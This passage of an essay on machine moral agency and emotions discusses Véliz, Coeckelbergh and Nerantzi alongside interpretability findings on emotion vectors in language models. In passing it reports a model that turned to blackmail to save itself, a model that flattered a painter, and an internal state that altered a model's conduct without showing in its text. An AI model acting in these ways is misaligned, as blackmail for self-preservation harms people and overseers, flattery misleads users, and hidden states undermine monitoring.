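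Véliz also argues that people can program an algorithm but not persuade it, and that a killer robot could never become a pacifist after considering the consequences of its actions. More recent systems make the first claim less clear. When a user asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to design game features that would keep young, poorer players spending, it listed the harms to them in its reasoning and refused. The "angry" vector was active while it listed the harms and subsided as it refused. Sofroniew and colleagues don't report whether it would still have refused without that activity. Véliz could reply that training produced the refusal. Upbringing produces many human refusals too, but people can sometimes reconsider their upbringing, and it is harder to say how far a model can reconsider its training.

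Like Robillard, she worries that the people behind the machines will escape blame, in her case because others treat the machines as moral agents. Their escaping blame wouldn't show that a machine's moral judgments are bad, or that emotions would improve them.

### Robots as psychopaths

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh argued in 2010 that robots that only followed rules would be like psychopaths, and therefore dangerous, because they would lack the emotions that help people notice moral differences. Nerantzi (2025), in *“All AIs are Psychopaths”?*, accepts the comparison only in part. On her account, AI systems and psychopaths both lack moral emotions such as guilt and compassion but can still choose effective means to their ends. She adds that psychopaths are conscious humans who could in principle have had these emotions, whereas there is no good evidence that AI systems can feel at all.

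Nerantzi's comparison of machines without emotions to psychopaths relies partly on Blair's early finding that psychopaths can't tell moral rules from conventional ones, which later studies have made doubtful. She also describes both as rationally self-interested, but a lack of emotion doesn't imply self-interest. A psychopath who cheats a widow wants her money, but a machine without emotions need not want anything for itself, and could have the goal of protecting her savings. The model that turned to blackmail is closer to the popular picture of a psychopath, since it harmed someone to save itself. However, its "desperate" vector was very active at the time, while people usually imagine that a psychopath would be calm.

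Coeckelbergh thought that robots might one day learn to *appear* to have emotions, and that this might be enough, since people also rely on appearances to judge each other's emotions. A manager who sees an employee blush and apologise takes him to be ashamed, with little other evidence.

Outward signs of emotion may be enough for many everyday dealings with a machine, but they are a poor guide to its judgment. Among people, such signs are useful because a blush is hard to fake and usually goes with shame. A language model can produce an apology as easily as any other text. The coding experiment also shows that an internal state can change what a model does without visibly affecting what it writes. Someone deciding whether to trust a machine at a checkpoint would learn more from its record with real cars and from anything inspectors could discover about its internal states.

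### A state that does the whole job

Functionalists define each kind of mental state by its causes and effects. On this view, fear is whatever state danger normally causes that focuses the agent's attention, prepares it to escape and leads it to avoid the same danger later. Functionalists would therefore count a machine's state as fear if it had all these causes and effects, even if the machine was made of silicon and had no pulse.

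Véliz answers a different version of functionalism, which holds that being a moral agent just means acting like one. She doubts that anyone will build a machine that always acts like one, because its programmers will give it some stand-in for what matters as its goal. A programmer who wants a robot not to make people suffer might tell it not to make them cry, and it would then refuse to vaccinate children. The model that flattered the painter made a similar mistake by treating encouragement as kindness. Such failures are a serious practical problem, but they don't show that a machine without them would still lack something it needed.

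A functionalist about emotion can also require a state to have the right causes and lasting effects, as well as the right behaviour. An actor who weeps on stage isn't grieving, because a script caused his tears and he carries on as normal afterwards. By this standard, the adaptor's number isn't guilt. It responds to some harms and takes weapons away, but it doesn't lead to an apology or an attempt to find out what went wrong. The emotion vectors do more, because they respond to many kinds of situation and affect both choices and conduct. They still do less than human emotions, because they don't seem to last and aren't tied to any particular individual.

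Critics of functionalism say that even a state that did everything fear does would not be fear if nobody felt it. James, who identified emotion with the feeling of bodily changes, would have agreed. Suppose engineers built a guard with a state that did everything compassion does in a good person's judgment. It would make the guard notice the child between the front seats, give the driver's life proper weight, and look for a way to avoid shooting. Functionalists would say this guard has compassion, so it isn't an example of an agent without emotions. Their critics would say it has no compassion but judges as well as someone who does. The two sides would disagree about what to call the state, but they would expect the guard to fire at the same cars. Their disagreement would matter more to a bereaved brother who wanted to know whether the guard was really sorry, and to anyone deciding whether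 the guard could suffer.
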